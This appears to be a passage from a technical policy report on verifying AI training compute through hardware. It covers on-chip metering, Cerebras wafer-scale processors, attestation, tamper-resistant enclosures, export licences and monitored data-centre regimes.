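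Data from outside the cluster creates another gap, since it might contain the results of an earlier run. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor vouch for such data, or that the system make developers wait before using it. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10^27 operations through successive runs would take at least 30 months.

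### What a network card can see

For a version that outside companies could add, Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the interlock in the network card. In that design, the guarantee processor would read part of the traffic between servers from a buffer as it passed through the card. The card can also read the accelerator's memory directly over PCIe.

A network card has less data to handle than an interlock closer to the accelerator would. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, but only 128 over the PCIe route to the wider network. The card can directly monitor only the PCIe traffic. For the rest, it relies on reading memory, and Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be for an owner to falsify what the card reads.

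NVLink traffic within an NVL72 bypasses the network card, so the interlock would detect a combined result leaving the rack but not the exchanges that produced it. To count the operations behind that result, it would need complete local counts from all 72 GPUs, or 144 compute dies in the Rubin version. A monitor at the edge of a wafer-scale system would miss even more of the internal traffic.

### How ready the designs are

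Ansari gives on-chip metering a single rating, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. But Ansari recommends adapted performance counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. Ansari also cites CNAS's estimate that chips with on-chip mechanisms would take another four years after development to become widespread enough.

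Petrie expects the security blocks to be straightforward to add, because chip designers routinely include circuits from other companies and the blocks use standard components. But only new chips could have them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work for accelerators with flexHEG hardware to be built and to displace older ones at the frontier. Petrie's blocks would probably take as long.

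Petrie and Aarne say a retrofitted or firmware-based flexHEG could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, and they propose a research effort costing $10 million to $100 million. They mention an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which is a useful component but far from demonstrating operation counting across a cluster. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, though they expect high physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years.

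Coarser methods could be used sooner. Ansari rates cloud companies' records of chip-hours as deployable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates another method as having medium feasibility in under a year. In this method, inspectors re-run samples of declared work and check that the declarations add up to the data centre's capacity. Neither method needs a new circuit on any die, but cloud records omit privately owned hardware, and inspectors need some form of access to the work they re-run.

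### Performance, audit and privacy

Ansari says the published literature has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne had roughly estimated part of this loss a year earlier, calculating that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 percent. Their estimate leaves out delays and the overhead of checking the work, so Ansari's objection still largely holds.

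The same arithmetic gives about 3 percent for Blackwell's NVLink traffic but 17 percent for the link between its two dies. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent in typical cases, or 5 percent if regulations required it. Treating each die as a separate accelerator would therefore be hard to justify on cost.

Anyone who relies on a meter also has to be able to inspect it. Performance counters are part of a proprietary chip whose maker may not want to reveal the design, and Petrie's blocks would require auditors to examine the main chip's layout. A separate guarantee processor could have an open design, which inspectors could compare with scans of randomly chosen samples. Ansari objects that this processor would be a single point of failure. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose using several processors from different manufacturers and comparing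 their results, which would require building and checking more hardware.

A detailed log of operations could also reveal how a company trains its models. Petrie and colleagues would keep the details on the devices and release only a signed conclusion, such as that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. To clear itself after a false alarm, for example, a developer may have to show what the chips were doing. The argument that monitoring can protect privacy is fairly strong for simple totals, because the devices can add up the numbers without showing them to an inspector. It is weaker for rules that require someone to judge what the work was for.

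Some governments may object more to the control that comes with the count than to the count itself. Petrie's blocks work only while an authority keeps issuing licences, so the authority can stop the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence. Petrie and colleagues point out that flexHEG could instead verify claims without being able to block anything, and adapted performance counters could work the same way. Petrie's blocks have no verification-only mode, because they limit use by ceasing to work without a licence.

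## Wafer-scale systems

The term "wafer-scale" covers two kinds of processor that pose different problems for monitoring. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes a processor from one undivided piece of a wafer. In TSMC's System-on-Wafer technology, the manufacturer tests separate dies and joins the good ones on a wafer-sized carrier.

The best-known product of the second kind is the training tile for Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla presented in 2021. Each tile has 25 dies of 645 square millimetres each, and Tesla reported a speed of about 9 petaflops per tile at 16 bits. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, though Elon Musk has since said that work on a successor would resume. TSMC is still developing its technology, and SIGOPS expects it to give a wafer-sized system tens of terabytes of off-chip memory in 2027.

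A verifier can treat a wafer of joined dies as a very large package. Each die can have its own key and firmware, so someone still has to confirm that all 25 are genuine and that the meter's total includes every one. Cerebras leaves its wafer undivided, which changes the verification problem more.

### One processor from one wafer

Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* gives the area of the company's current processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, as 46,225 square millimetres. The processor is a square with 215-millimetre sides and covers about two-thirds of a 300-millimetre wafer. It has 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 small cores.

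The reticle limit applies to Cerebras too, so TSMC prints the processor in many separate exposures. It runs wires across the gaps between the exposed areas, where a factory would normally saw the wafer apart. Cerebras (2026) calls these areas "die" in the prospectus for its May share offering, but they are never cut apart, so the finished processor is a single die.

In its prospectus, Cerebras describes its wafer as 58 times larger than an NVIDIA B200 "chip", meaning one of the B200's two dies, but as having 19 times as many transistors as the whole B200 "package". The wafer has about 29 times as much silicon as the package.

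Cerebras sells the wafer inside a complete system:

| | CS-3 (2024) | CS-4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per system | 1 | 3 |
| Advertised speed per wafer | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |
| Memory on each wafer | 44 gigabytes | 44 gigabytes |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 21 petabytes per second | 43.2 petabytes per second |
| Bandwidth off each wafer | 1.2 terabits per second | 2.4 terabits per second |

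The off-wafer figures come from *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026). *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* also reports that better cooling and power delivery let the CS-4 run the same wafer as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed. Cerebras markets the Turbo as a new processor. If this report is right, a regulator who knows only an owner's wafer design could be wrong about the wafer's speed by a factor of two.

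The advertised speeds are too high to compare directly with a GPU's. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, the CS-4's total of 750 petaflops is for sparse 16-bit arithmetic, in which the hardware skips zeros. Older sources allow a rough estimate for dense arithmetic. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives 7.5 petaflops for the previous wafer, the WSE-2, apparently without sparsity. Cerebras (2024) said the WSE-3 doubled the WSE-2's performance, which would put the WSE-3 at about 15 petaflops and the Turbo at about 30.

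On that estimate, the Turbo's total processing performance (TPP) is 30,000 × 16 = 480,000, or about 3.4 times that of a Rubin package. The gap in advertised speed is much larger, at 250 petaflops against Rubin's 17.5.

### Routing around defects

The yield problem that pushed other makers towards smaller dies is far worse for a whole wafer. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a processor of 462 square centimetres would have about 46 defects on average, and the chance of it having none would be about one in 10^20.

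Cerebras designs the wafer to work with defects. Lockwood puts the number of physical cores at around 970,000, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. Testing identifies the faulty cores, and the system shuts them down and routes data around them through spare links. SIGOPS explains that the driver then remaps the connections so that programmers see a complete rectangular grid.

The software looks the same on every wafer, but the pattern of disabled cores underneath should differ from one wafer to the next.

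### Where the model is kept

A wafer's 44 gigabytes can hold about 22 billion parameters at two bytes each, far fewer than a frontier model has. For training, Cerebras developed "weight streaming", which keeps the model's weights (its learned parameters) in a separate memory system called MemoryX. A second unit, SwarmX, connects MemoryX to the wafers. One training step works roughly like this:

1. MemoryX sends out the weights one layer at a time, and SwarmX copies them to every wafer.
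2. Each wafer applies the layer to its own share of the training data. It keeps the intermediate results but not the weights.
3. The wafers work back through the layers and send out gradients, the numbers that indicate how each weight should change.
4. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all the wafers, and MemoryX updates the weights.

Cerebras offered the CS-3 with 1.5 terabytes, 12 terabytes or 1.2 petabytes of external memory. The largest option has more than 27,000 times the capacity of the wafer's own memory.

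When running a trained model, Cerebras keeps all the weights on the wafers because fetching them from outside would be too slow. A large model must therefore be spread over many wafers, each holding some of the layers. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least about 20 wafers to handle its longest inputs and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

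Even a processor this large is therefore only part of the machine that trains or runs a frontier model.

### Identifying a wafer

An undivided wafer is easier to identify than a package of chiplets, because the owner can't separate or replace parts of it. A secret key on the wafer would identify all of its computing silicon, so no die would need to authenticate its neighbours.

Cerebras's manufacturing process would also make a reliable record easier to keep. TSMC makes the wafers and another company, ASE, adds wiring layers, but Cerebras does the final wafer packaging and testing in Sunnyvale, California. Cerebras promises "full product traceability" in its prospectus. A single company could therefore record every wafer and the system that contains it.

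The system around the wafer is much easier to take apart than the wafer itself. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* describes each wafer in the CS-4 as part of a "backpack", a module with its own power conversion, cooling, network connections and control electronics. Three of these plug into a rack. The network module is replaceable in the field, and Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras is working to make wafer trays easier to swap. A key stored in the rack would stay behind when a technician removed a backpack, and a key stored in the control electronics would identify the wafer only while the two stayed together.

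A regulator would also have fewer units to track, though the advantage is smaller than the size of the wafer suggests. Matching the TPP of one NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Rubin packages, would take about 21 Turbo wafers in seven CS-4 racks.

The number of wafers is also growing quickly. In May, Cerebras had deployed more than 100 exaflops of computing power, equivalent to about 800 WSE-3s at the advertised speed. OpenAI had already committed to buying 750 megawatts of capacity over three years. At the 125 to 135 kilowatts that Xie and colleagues give for a CS-4 rack, that could power roughly 17,000 wafers, before allowing for cooling and other equipment. In August, Cerebras (2026) said its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during the year. These numbers are still small beside the millions of GPUs that NVIDIA ships annually, but too large for inspectors to know every machine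 individually.

### The public record on attestation

Cerebras' (2026) announcement of the CS-4 covers power, cooling and networking in some detail but does not mention a root of trust, secure boot or attestation. The company's job adverts mention all three. In one from 2026, Cerebras seeks an engineer to "drive secure boot, measured boot, and attestation strategies" for everything from the wafer-scale system to its host computers. In another, it seeks someone to design mechanisms such as secure boot and a root of trust. Cerebras' *Product Security Architect* also lists enforcing "trusted computing boundaries" across its hardware.

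These adverts are good evidence that Cerebras is working on the problem, but they don't show whether the machines it has already sold have a root of trust, since a company might hire such people either to build its first one or to improve an existing one. A regulator would need to ask Cerebras which part holds the key, what that part measures at start-up, and whether an outsider can check the result.

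The adverts also indicate that a wafer-scale machine has several components, even though its processor is a single piece. The new engineer would help secure software that runs on small microcontrollers, on the logic that monitors the wafer, and on ordinary processors running Linux. Any of these could misbehave even if the wafer were genuine.

Xie and colleagues describe the network module as an FPGA card that translates between Cerebras's own signals and standard Ethernet. An FPGA can be reconfigured, so a verifier would need to know the card's current configuration as well as its model. This matters most for any scheme that relies on monitoring data at the wafer's edge, since that data passes through the card.

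Defects could complicate attestation too. NVIDIA's memory repairs on some Hopper GPUs changed the chips' measurements and caused false alarms. On a Cerebras wafer, disabled parts are normal. If the measurements included the map of disabled cores, Cerebras would have to supply a separate reference value for each wafer. The company describes its design as "fail-in-place", which suggests the map may also change while a wafer is in service. Leaving the map out would avoid these problems, but the attestation would give no evidence of how many cores were active.

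### How little of the work crosses the edge

A meter at the edge of a processor can observe only the data that goes in and out. Dividing a processor's peak speed by its external bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do for each byte that crosses the edge at full speed:

| Processor | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Number format | External bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Operations per byte |
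|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dojo tile | 9,000 | 16-bit, dense | 36,000 | 250 |
| H100 | 989 | 16-bit, dense | 900 | 1,100 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8-bit, dense | 900 | 2,200 |
| Rubin package | 17,500 | 8-bit, dense | 3,600 | 4,900 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, estimated | 30,000 | 16-bit, dense | 300 | 100,000 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, advertised | 250,000 | 16-bit, sparse | 300 | 830,000 |

The bandwidth figures for the two NVIDIA processors cover only NVLink, so including their other links would lower their ratios somewhat. NVIDIA adds together traffic in both directions, while Cerebras probably counts one direction, as is usual for Ethernet. Counting both would halve Cerebras's estimated dense ratio to 50,000 operations per byte, which is still about 45 times the H100's at 16 bits and ten times Rubin's at 8 bits.

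Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) gives the external bandwidth of a CS-4 as 7.2 terabits per second. That is 900 gigabytes per second across its three wafers, the same as the published NVLink figure for one H100.

The Dojo tile is at the opposite extreme, performing even fewer operations per byte than an H100, because Tesla designed its tiles to exchange data rapidly with their neighbours. A wafer-sized processor's work therefore need not be hidden from a monitor at the edge. It is hidden on Cerebras's processor because the designers kept as much communication as possible on the wafer.

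A Rubin rack has a similar ratio of compute to external bandwidth to a Cerebras wafer. Each GPU in NVIDIA's NVL72 has 1.6 terabits per second (200 gigabytes per second) of networking beyond the rack. At 8-bit precision, the rack can do about 87,500 operations for each byte that enters or leaves over this network. But an inspector could, in principle, put a monitor on the NVLink cables inside the rack, whereas the equivalent wires on a wafer are part of the silicon.

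These ratios describe what the hardware can do at full speed, but the actual ratio depends on the job. In weight streaming, suppose that a model has N parameters and each wafer processes T tokens (pieces of text) per step. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. If the weights enter the wafer twice, once for each pass through the layers, and the gradients leave once, all at two bytes per number, then

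operations ÷ bytes crossing the edge ≈ 6NT ÷ 6N = T

An operator who gave each wafer ten times as many tokens per step would get ten times as much computation from the same traffic, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of computation. A monitor that could interpret the traffic would give a better estimate, because the weights and the training data both have to enter the wafer, and they would reveal the number of parameters (N) and tokens (T). The estimate would still depend on the assumption that the wafer was doing only the ordinary calculation.

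Running a finished model produces even less off-wafer traffic per operation for a monitor to observe. If a wafer permanently holds 20 billion parameters, it does about 40 billion operations per token. It might receive 10,000 two-byte numbers from the previous wafer and send 10,000 to the next, a total of 40 kilobytes. That is about a million operations per byte transferred.

A reliable count would have to come from inside the wafer, where the undivided design has some advantages. The owner can't leave out a metered region, and the cores are identical, so auditors would have to examine just one core design and the connections between cores. The security blocks that Petrie proposes have 40,000 transistors each, so putting one in each of the 900,000 cores would use only about 0.9 percent of the wafer's transistors. But Cerebras would have to add them to a new wafer design, because existing wafers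 can't be changed.

Cerebras's own records could help sooner. The company rents out machines through its cloud and operates large clusters for some customers, and its cluster software already handles scheduling and telemetry. A regulator could ask Cerebras for the wafer-hours used on the machines it operates, as it might ask any cloud company for chip-hours. The regulator would have to apply different speeds to CS-3 and CS-4 hours. For machines that customers run on their own premises, it would have to rely on the customers.

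### Export licences and the Gulf

3A090, the US export control entry for advanced AI chips, has no separate category for wafer-scale processors. Cerebras wafers easily exceed its main TPP threshold of 4,800; even the older WSE-2 would have a TPP of about 120,000. A computer containing such a wafer would fall under the related entry 4A090.

The Turbo's performance density is only about 10, compared with about 82 for Rubin, partly because so much of the wafer is memory. The low density does not affect its status, since the density test matters only for slower chips. The wafer is also far above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of exports to China.

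Cerebras says in its securities filings that the October 2023 rules imposed licence requirements on "certain components of our products" for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates (UAE). This mattered greatly to Cerebras because G42, an AI company based in the UAE, accounted for 83 percent of its revenue that year.

By 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had granted a licence to export the CS-2 to G42. But according to the *Risk Factors* chapter of Cerebras's first filing for a share offering, made that year, all the systems G42 had bought or ordered were in the United States or expected to go there. Those machines needed no export licence, although a foreign company owned them. A rule based on the hardware's location gives a regulator little control over such arrangements.

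According to EnterpriseAM, the US committee that reviews foreign investment looked into whether G42's stake in Cerebras could give Beijing access to advanced chips through G42's ties to Chinese technology companies. The committee cleared the investment after Cerebras converted G42's stake into non-voting shares with no influence on the board.

According to the 2026 prospectus, Cerebras now has broader export licences, which let it send CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and to MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The licences require both Cerebras and its customer to meet "rigorous security and compliance obligations" to prevent diversion and abuse. Cerebras expects to spend more on processes, technology and staff to meet these obligations. If either side fails to meet them, BIS may revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has manufactured the machines.

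The prospectus does not specify those obligations where it describes the licences, so they could involve anything from guards and inspections to technical checks on the systems' location. The licences show that US officials were willing to approve exports of wafer-scale systems to the Gulf if someone kept control of them after delivery. EnterpriseAM reports that Cerebras is also deploying infrastructure in the UAE's Stargate project.

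Cerebras describes the licences by system model, which would be a poor unit for limiting quantity. A CS-3 contains one wafer, while a CS-4 contains three, each twice as fast. If a licence limited only the number of systems, CS-4s would provide six times as much computing power as the same number of CS-3s. A limit in TPP would avoid this.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access uses TPP. On the dense estimate, about 25 Turbo wafers, or between eight and nine CS-4 racks, would reach the rule's data-centre threshold of 12 million TPP.

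## Which physical unit the rules should apply to

Governments have certified tamper-resistant hardware for decades, and their standards do not require the protected unit to be a single die. The main US standard, FIPS 140-3 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers "cryptographic modules", which are devices that store secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. To get a certificate, a manufacturer declares a boundary around its module, and a laboratory tests whether everything inside meets the standard.

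### How FIPS 140-3 draws a boundary

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) lists the standard's three physical forms. A single-chip module is one packaged chip. A multiple-chip embedded module, such as an expansion card, has several chips and fits inside a larger product. A multiple-chip standalone module, such as a secure server, has its own protected box.

The physical requirements rise over four levels:

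| Level | What the module needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and an opaque covering |
| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure that resists probing and erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against induced faults |

A single-chip module can meet the upper levels with a hard, opaque coating whose removal would probably ruin the chip. In a module with several chips, the barrier must also cover the wiring between them. Manufacturers usually put the whole assembly in a solid enclosure or pour resin over it.

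In this standard, "single chip" means a single package, however many dies it contains. AMD (2025) has a Level 1 certificate for a security circuit in its EPYC 9000 server processors. It classes the circuit as a single-chip module whose physical perimeter is the outside of the package. One of the processors tested, the EPYC 9654, has 12 processor dies and one die for input and output.

However, the certificate covers far less than those 13 dies. The cryptographic boundary contains only the circuits for checking a signature and a small piece of firmware. They verify one database of keys when the processor starts, and then the firmware unloads itself. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* also lists guidance on "sub-chip cryptographic subsystems", which take up only part of a chip. A regulator who wanted to rely on a certificate would therefore have to check what the boundary includes.

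Marvell's *LS2 HSM Family Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) describes a hardware security module, a card that companies plug into a server to guard their most important keys. The LS2 holds a control processor, a microcontroller, working memory and flash storage, and is certified at Level 3 as a multiple-chip embedded module. Its boundary is the outer edge of the card, but Marvell excludes one network connector on the grounds that the firmware blocks it. An inspector would need to know about an exclusion like this, even if it is harmless.

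Level 4 modules exist too. NIST's *Certificate #4558* covers an IBM card, and its *Certificate #3932* covers the ENFORCER R1, a standalone unit that erases its secrets as soon as someone breaches the enclosure. The ENFORCER's maker, Private Machines, also sells a complete Level 4 server, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*. A rule could therefore treat a sealed card or server as one unit, regardless of how many dies it contains.

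Certificates also expire, sometimes before the hardware wears out. All of these Level 4 products were certified under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* lists a five-year certificate for that product that ended in May 2026. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical on 21 September 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. A treaty that relied on certified enclosures would need a policy for accelerators still running after their certificates lapsed.

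### Evidence of tampering and response to it

A tamper-evident enclosure only leaves a mark for an inspector to find, while a tamper-responsive one detects the interference and acts at once. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough if a developer only has to prove what its accelerators did in the past, because nobody could break many seals without an inspector noticing. They say that if the developer has to guarantee what the accelerators will do in future, the enclosure must permanently disable them before an attacker can get past the rules.

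FIPS 140-3 requires a milder response, in which a hardware security module erases its keys when it detects tampering. This is sufficient for the module because a thief wants the keys. An AI accelerator without keys can no longer sign anything, but its arithmetic circuits still work, so an owner who wanted only the computing power might welcome the erasure.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the silicon itself. Capacitors could release a surge of voltage that destroys critical parts, and a company other than the chip maker could add them to existing designs. The chip maker could instead spread one-time switches called antifuses through the chip, so that triggering them disables it. The most experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material that burns the chip's surface. Each would make a false alarm much more expensive, because the owner would lose a GPU instead of having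 to reload a key.

The enclosure also needs sensors and a power supply. A common design embeds a fine mesh of conductors in the wall and measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if anyone cuts or drills through the wall. A battery keeps the sensors running when the accelerator is unplugged.

Another design needs no battery because it derives the device's secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, using a physically unclonable function. Breaking the wall changes those properties, so the device can't recreate the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without active sensors. Losing the key would also disable the accelerator only if the key unlocked something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of that firmware could then unlock every device.

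Evidence and response can also work together over a network. Petrie and Aarne suggest one version in which each accelerator frequently sends a signed "all OK" message, and officials investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. This helps with the problem of seals that nobody inspects, though a power cut or a broken cable would also stop the messages.

### How much to put in one enclosure

The flexHEG enclosure could surround one chip, one circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they need less integration with a particular accelerator. Trays and racks have standard dimensions, so the same enclosure might suit several products.

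The enclosure's size also determines which links need encryption. If it surrounds a Rubin package, the link between the two dies and the traffic to memory stay inside, but 3,600 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic leaves and needs encryption. If it surrounds an NVL72 rack, NVLink stays inside too, and only the network traffic leaves, at 200 gigabytes per second for each GPU, which reduces the encryption work by a factor of 18.

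Heat is a problem for units of every size. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the barrier also surrounds the cooling plate, either pipes have to pass through it or a sealed loop of liquid inside has to transfer its heat to a second loop outside. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure.

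Repairs count most heavily against large enclosures, because for security nobody should open one after sealing it. If a share p of accelerators fails each year, the chance that an enclosure of n accelerators has at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an illustrative annual failure rate of 5 percent per accelerator, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 5 percent for a single accelerator, 19 percent for a tray of four and 97.5 percent for a rack of 72. After four years, a sealed rack would have about 59 working GPUs. The owner could install spare GPUs at the start, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where data travels through a grid and one dead device disrupts its neighbours' routes.

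An attacker who defeats a large enclosure also gains access to more GPUs at once. If defeating an enclosure costs $1 million in labour and equipment, the attack would be prohibitively expensive for one GPU, but for a rack it would cost about $14,000 per GPU, which is less than the price of a new one. A larger enclosure also has more surface area where flaws can occur.

Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting more than one physical unit. The chip would have its own protection, which would take advanced laboratory tools to tamper with, and a larger enclosure would make it harder to bring those tools close. They say the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, judging by the public literature, but that a state could probably do it. Nobody knows how much effort it would then take to defeat each additional device, which is what matters most for a treaty. An attack that takes a month per chip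 could expose some secrets but couldn't free a large cluster from monitoring.

### Keys in ordinary server processors

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that recovered attestation keys from server processors. Intel and AMD replied that their threat models for these products excluded attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

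This position suits a company that rents a protected server, because the cloud provider guards the building, but when a rule targets the building's owner, the guards work for the adversary.

An owner with a copied key could answer attestation requests and location checks from a different machine. The maker can revoke the key only after learning that someone has copied it.

Petrie and Aarne had already judged that verification based on these protected environments would probably fail against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access. They still thought it might be adequate for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For verification between states, they would add tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies watching for evasion attempts. The attacks and the makers' replies support that caution. Until accelerators and their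 host processors sit in purpose-built enclosures, a regulator should assume that their keys are only about as secure as the room housing the hardware.

### Comparing the candidates

A unit of governance may have to serve for counting, identifying, sealing and measuring, and none of the five usual candidates is good at all four:

| Unit | Counting | Identifying | Sealing | Measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
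| Die | Poor, since dies differ and are out of sight | Exact, if every die has a key | Only with coatings or built-in circuits | Best for arithmetic, if every die has a meter |
| Package | Good, with a performance figure | Good for location, conditional for firmware | Possible, but heat must get out | Covers power; operations need every die |
| Enclosed board or tray | Fair, as contents vary | Good while the seal holds | Proven for security cards, not for accelerators | Sees traffic entering and leaving |
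| Rack | Poor, as contents change with each generation | Needs a trusted list of parts | Simple to build, hard to maintain | Total power and outside traffic |
| Data centre | Good, as total performance | By inspection and records | Guards, cameras and seals | Electricity and declared work |

The argument for applying the rules to the die is that the computing happens there, so an owner can't route arithmetic around a meter or licence check on the same silicon. Petrie and Aarne add that if the governance circuit is on the accelerator's die, the same mask prints both, so nobody can divert some of the chips before a later factory adds the controls.

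The die is a poor unit for the rules because dies range in size from AMD's small ones to Cerebras's wafer-sized one. A limit on the number of dies would encourage companies to choose whichever design fit the most computing power into the permitted number. Nobody could check the number of dies without opening packages or trusting the maker's records.

The package is the best general-purpose unit. Customers buy it, customs officers can see it, and the owner can't add dies to it. US export controls already seem to measure total processing performance (TPP) by the package, and one key on an intact package is enough for a location check.

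The main weakness of using the package as the unit is that a package gives no information about the machine around it. Seventy-two Rubin packages may be spread over nine unrelated servers or work as one accelerator, and the count is the same either way. The package also can't be treated as a single trustworthy computer unless the die that signs for it has checked the firmware of the other dies.

An enclosed board or tray could put more of the relevant parts behind one seal. Each tray in NVIDIA's current racks has four GPUs and two host CPUs, so sealing the tray would protect the CPU keys that GPU attestation partly relies on. A host that signed a location check would also be inseparable from its GPUs. Export control entry 4A090 already covers circuit boards that contain controlled chips. The certified security cards are a limited precedent, because no company has publicly described a tray-sized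 enclosure that detects intrusion over its whole surface, removes several kilowatts of heat and runs for years without repair. NVLink traffic leaving the tray would also have to be encrypted.

The rack matches the machine that developers use. One barrier would cover the GPUs, their switches and the cables that join them, so the owner couldn't secretly change which GPUs shared the fast links. But a sealed rack would be hard to keep running, and a regulator would have to revise any rule written for racks as NVIDIA put more computing power into each one.

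Officials can start regulating whole data centres without any new chip hardware. They can add up the TPP of everything inside, read the electricity meter, and post guards. But a data centre's boundaries are partly a matter of definition, so a rule has to say when two linked buildings count as one. The rule also can't be enforced at sites that officials don't know exist.

### Gathering chips in monitored facilities

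Some proposals for international agreements would make the facility the central unit and require owners to bring their chips to it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This requires officials to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring as factories make them, and find hidden chips.

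In the proposed regime, every AI accelerator is in a monitored facility. Inspectors initially have ongoing physical access. Tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms and repeat runs of declared work all provide evidence about what the chips are doing. If the evidence is not good enough, inspectors have the hardware switched off and keep checking that it stays off. As a last resort, they shut down the building, which is simple because the power enters at one place.

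Koopmanschap and Barten classify eight proposals, only one of which, by their account, explicitly requires owners to consolidate chips in monitored facilities. That proposal is a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Six of the other seven include on-site inspectors. Seven of the eight include a register of where chips are, and four include on-chip verification. Inspections and registers are therefore much more common in these proposals than a requirement to move the hardware.

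The technical case for consolidation is strong. It works on chips with no special security features, and it makes most of the problems with multi-die packages less urgent. If inspectors can see that a rack is switched off, they don't need a signature from each of its 144 compute dies. They can also check seals, compare serial numbers and notice missing trays.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the regime to be enough for the chips it covers, and think new production is manageable too. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds EUV machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its place in a data centre. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the agreement would halt production there.

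They expect enforcement to fail first on hidden capacity. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which identified the locations of only 15 percent of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better, but it would start with many chips unaccounted for.

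Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. That limit is worryingly high, because 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months. Newer chips make the problem worse. About 4,400 B200s have the same combined TPP and draw roughly three-quarters of the power, and the same TPP fits in 16 racks of Rubins.

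Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The omission matters most for the last resort, cutting the power, because inspectors can do that only while the host government lets them stay. A government that expelled them would keep a large, working cluster assembled under the agreement. Scattered chips would be harder to monitor, but a government would gain less by seizing them.

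### Where no inspector can go

Chip-level control is most valuable in that situation. A mechanism inside the processor goes wherever the processor goes, including to a military base, a secret site or a country that has left the agreement. If the chip needs a fresh licence every few weeks, it stops working when it no longer receives them, even if nobody knows where it is.

The same feature would help with hidden sites that satellites miss. A smuggler would have to keep renewing a chip's licence to keep it running, and the issuer could ask for a timed reply with each request. If an agreement relied on inspectors alone, they would first have to find the building.

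Some of this might be possible without new chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a maker could write firmware for existing accelerators that requires occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. Secure boot would stop owners from installing a version without the check. Regulators could issue each authorisation only after auditors had seen evidence that earlier work complied. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot doesn't fully withstand physical attacks, and the firmware would have to reach chips whose owners might refuse the update.

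Stronger versions of on-chip monitoring would need new accelerators, and they would have to resist tampering without other safeguards. In a monitored facility, cameras and visitors help make up for a weak seal, but at a secret site the owner can work on a chip indefinitely. The present evidence doesn't support relying on the chip alone against a state with good laboratories. On-chip monitoring could still make diversion slower and more expensive, which may be enough for an export rule.

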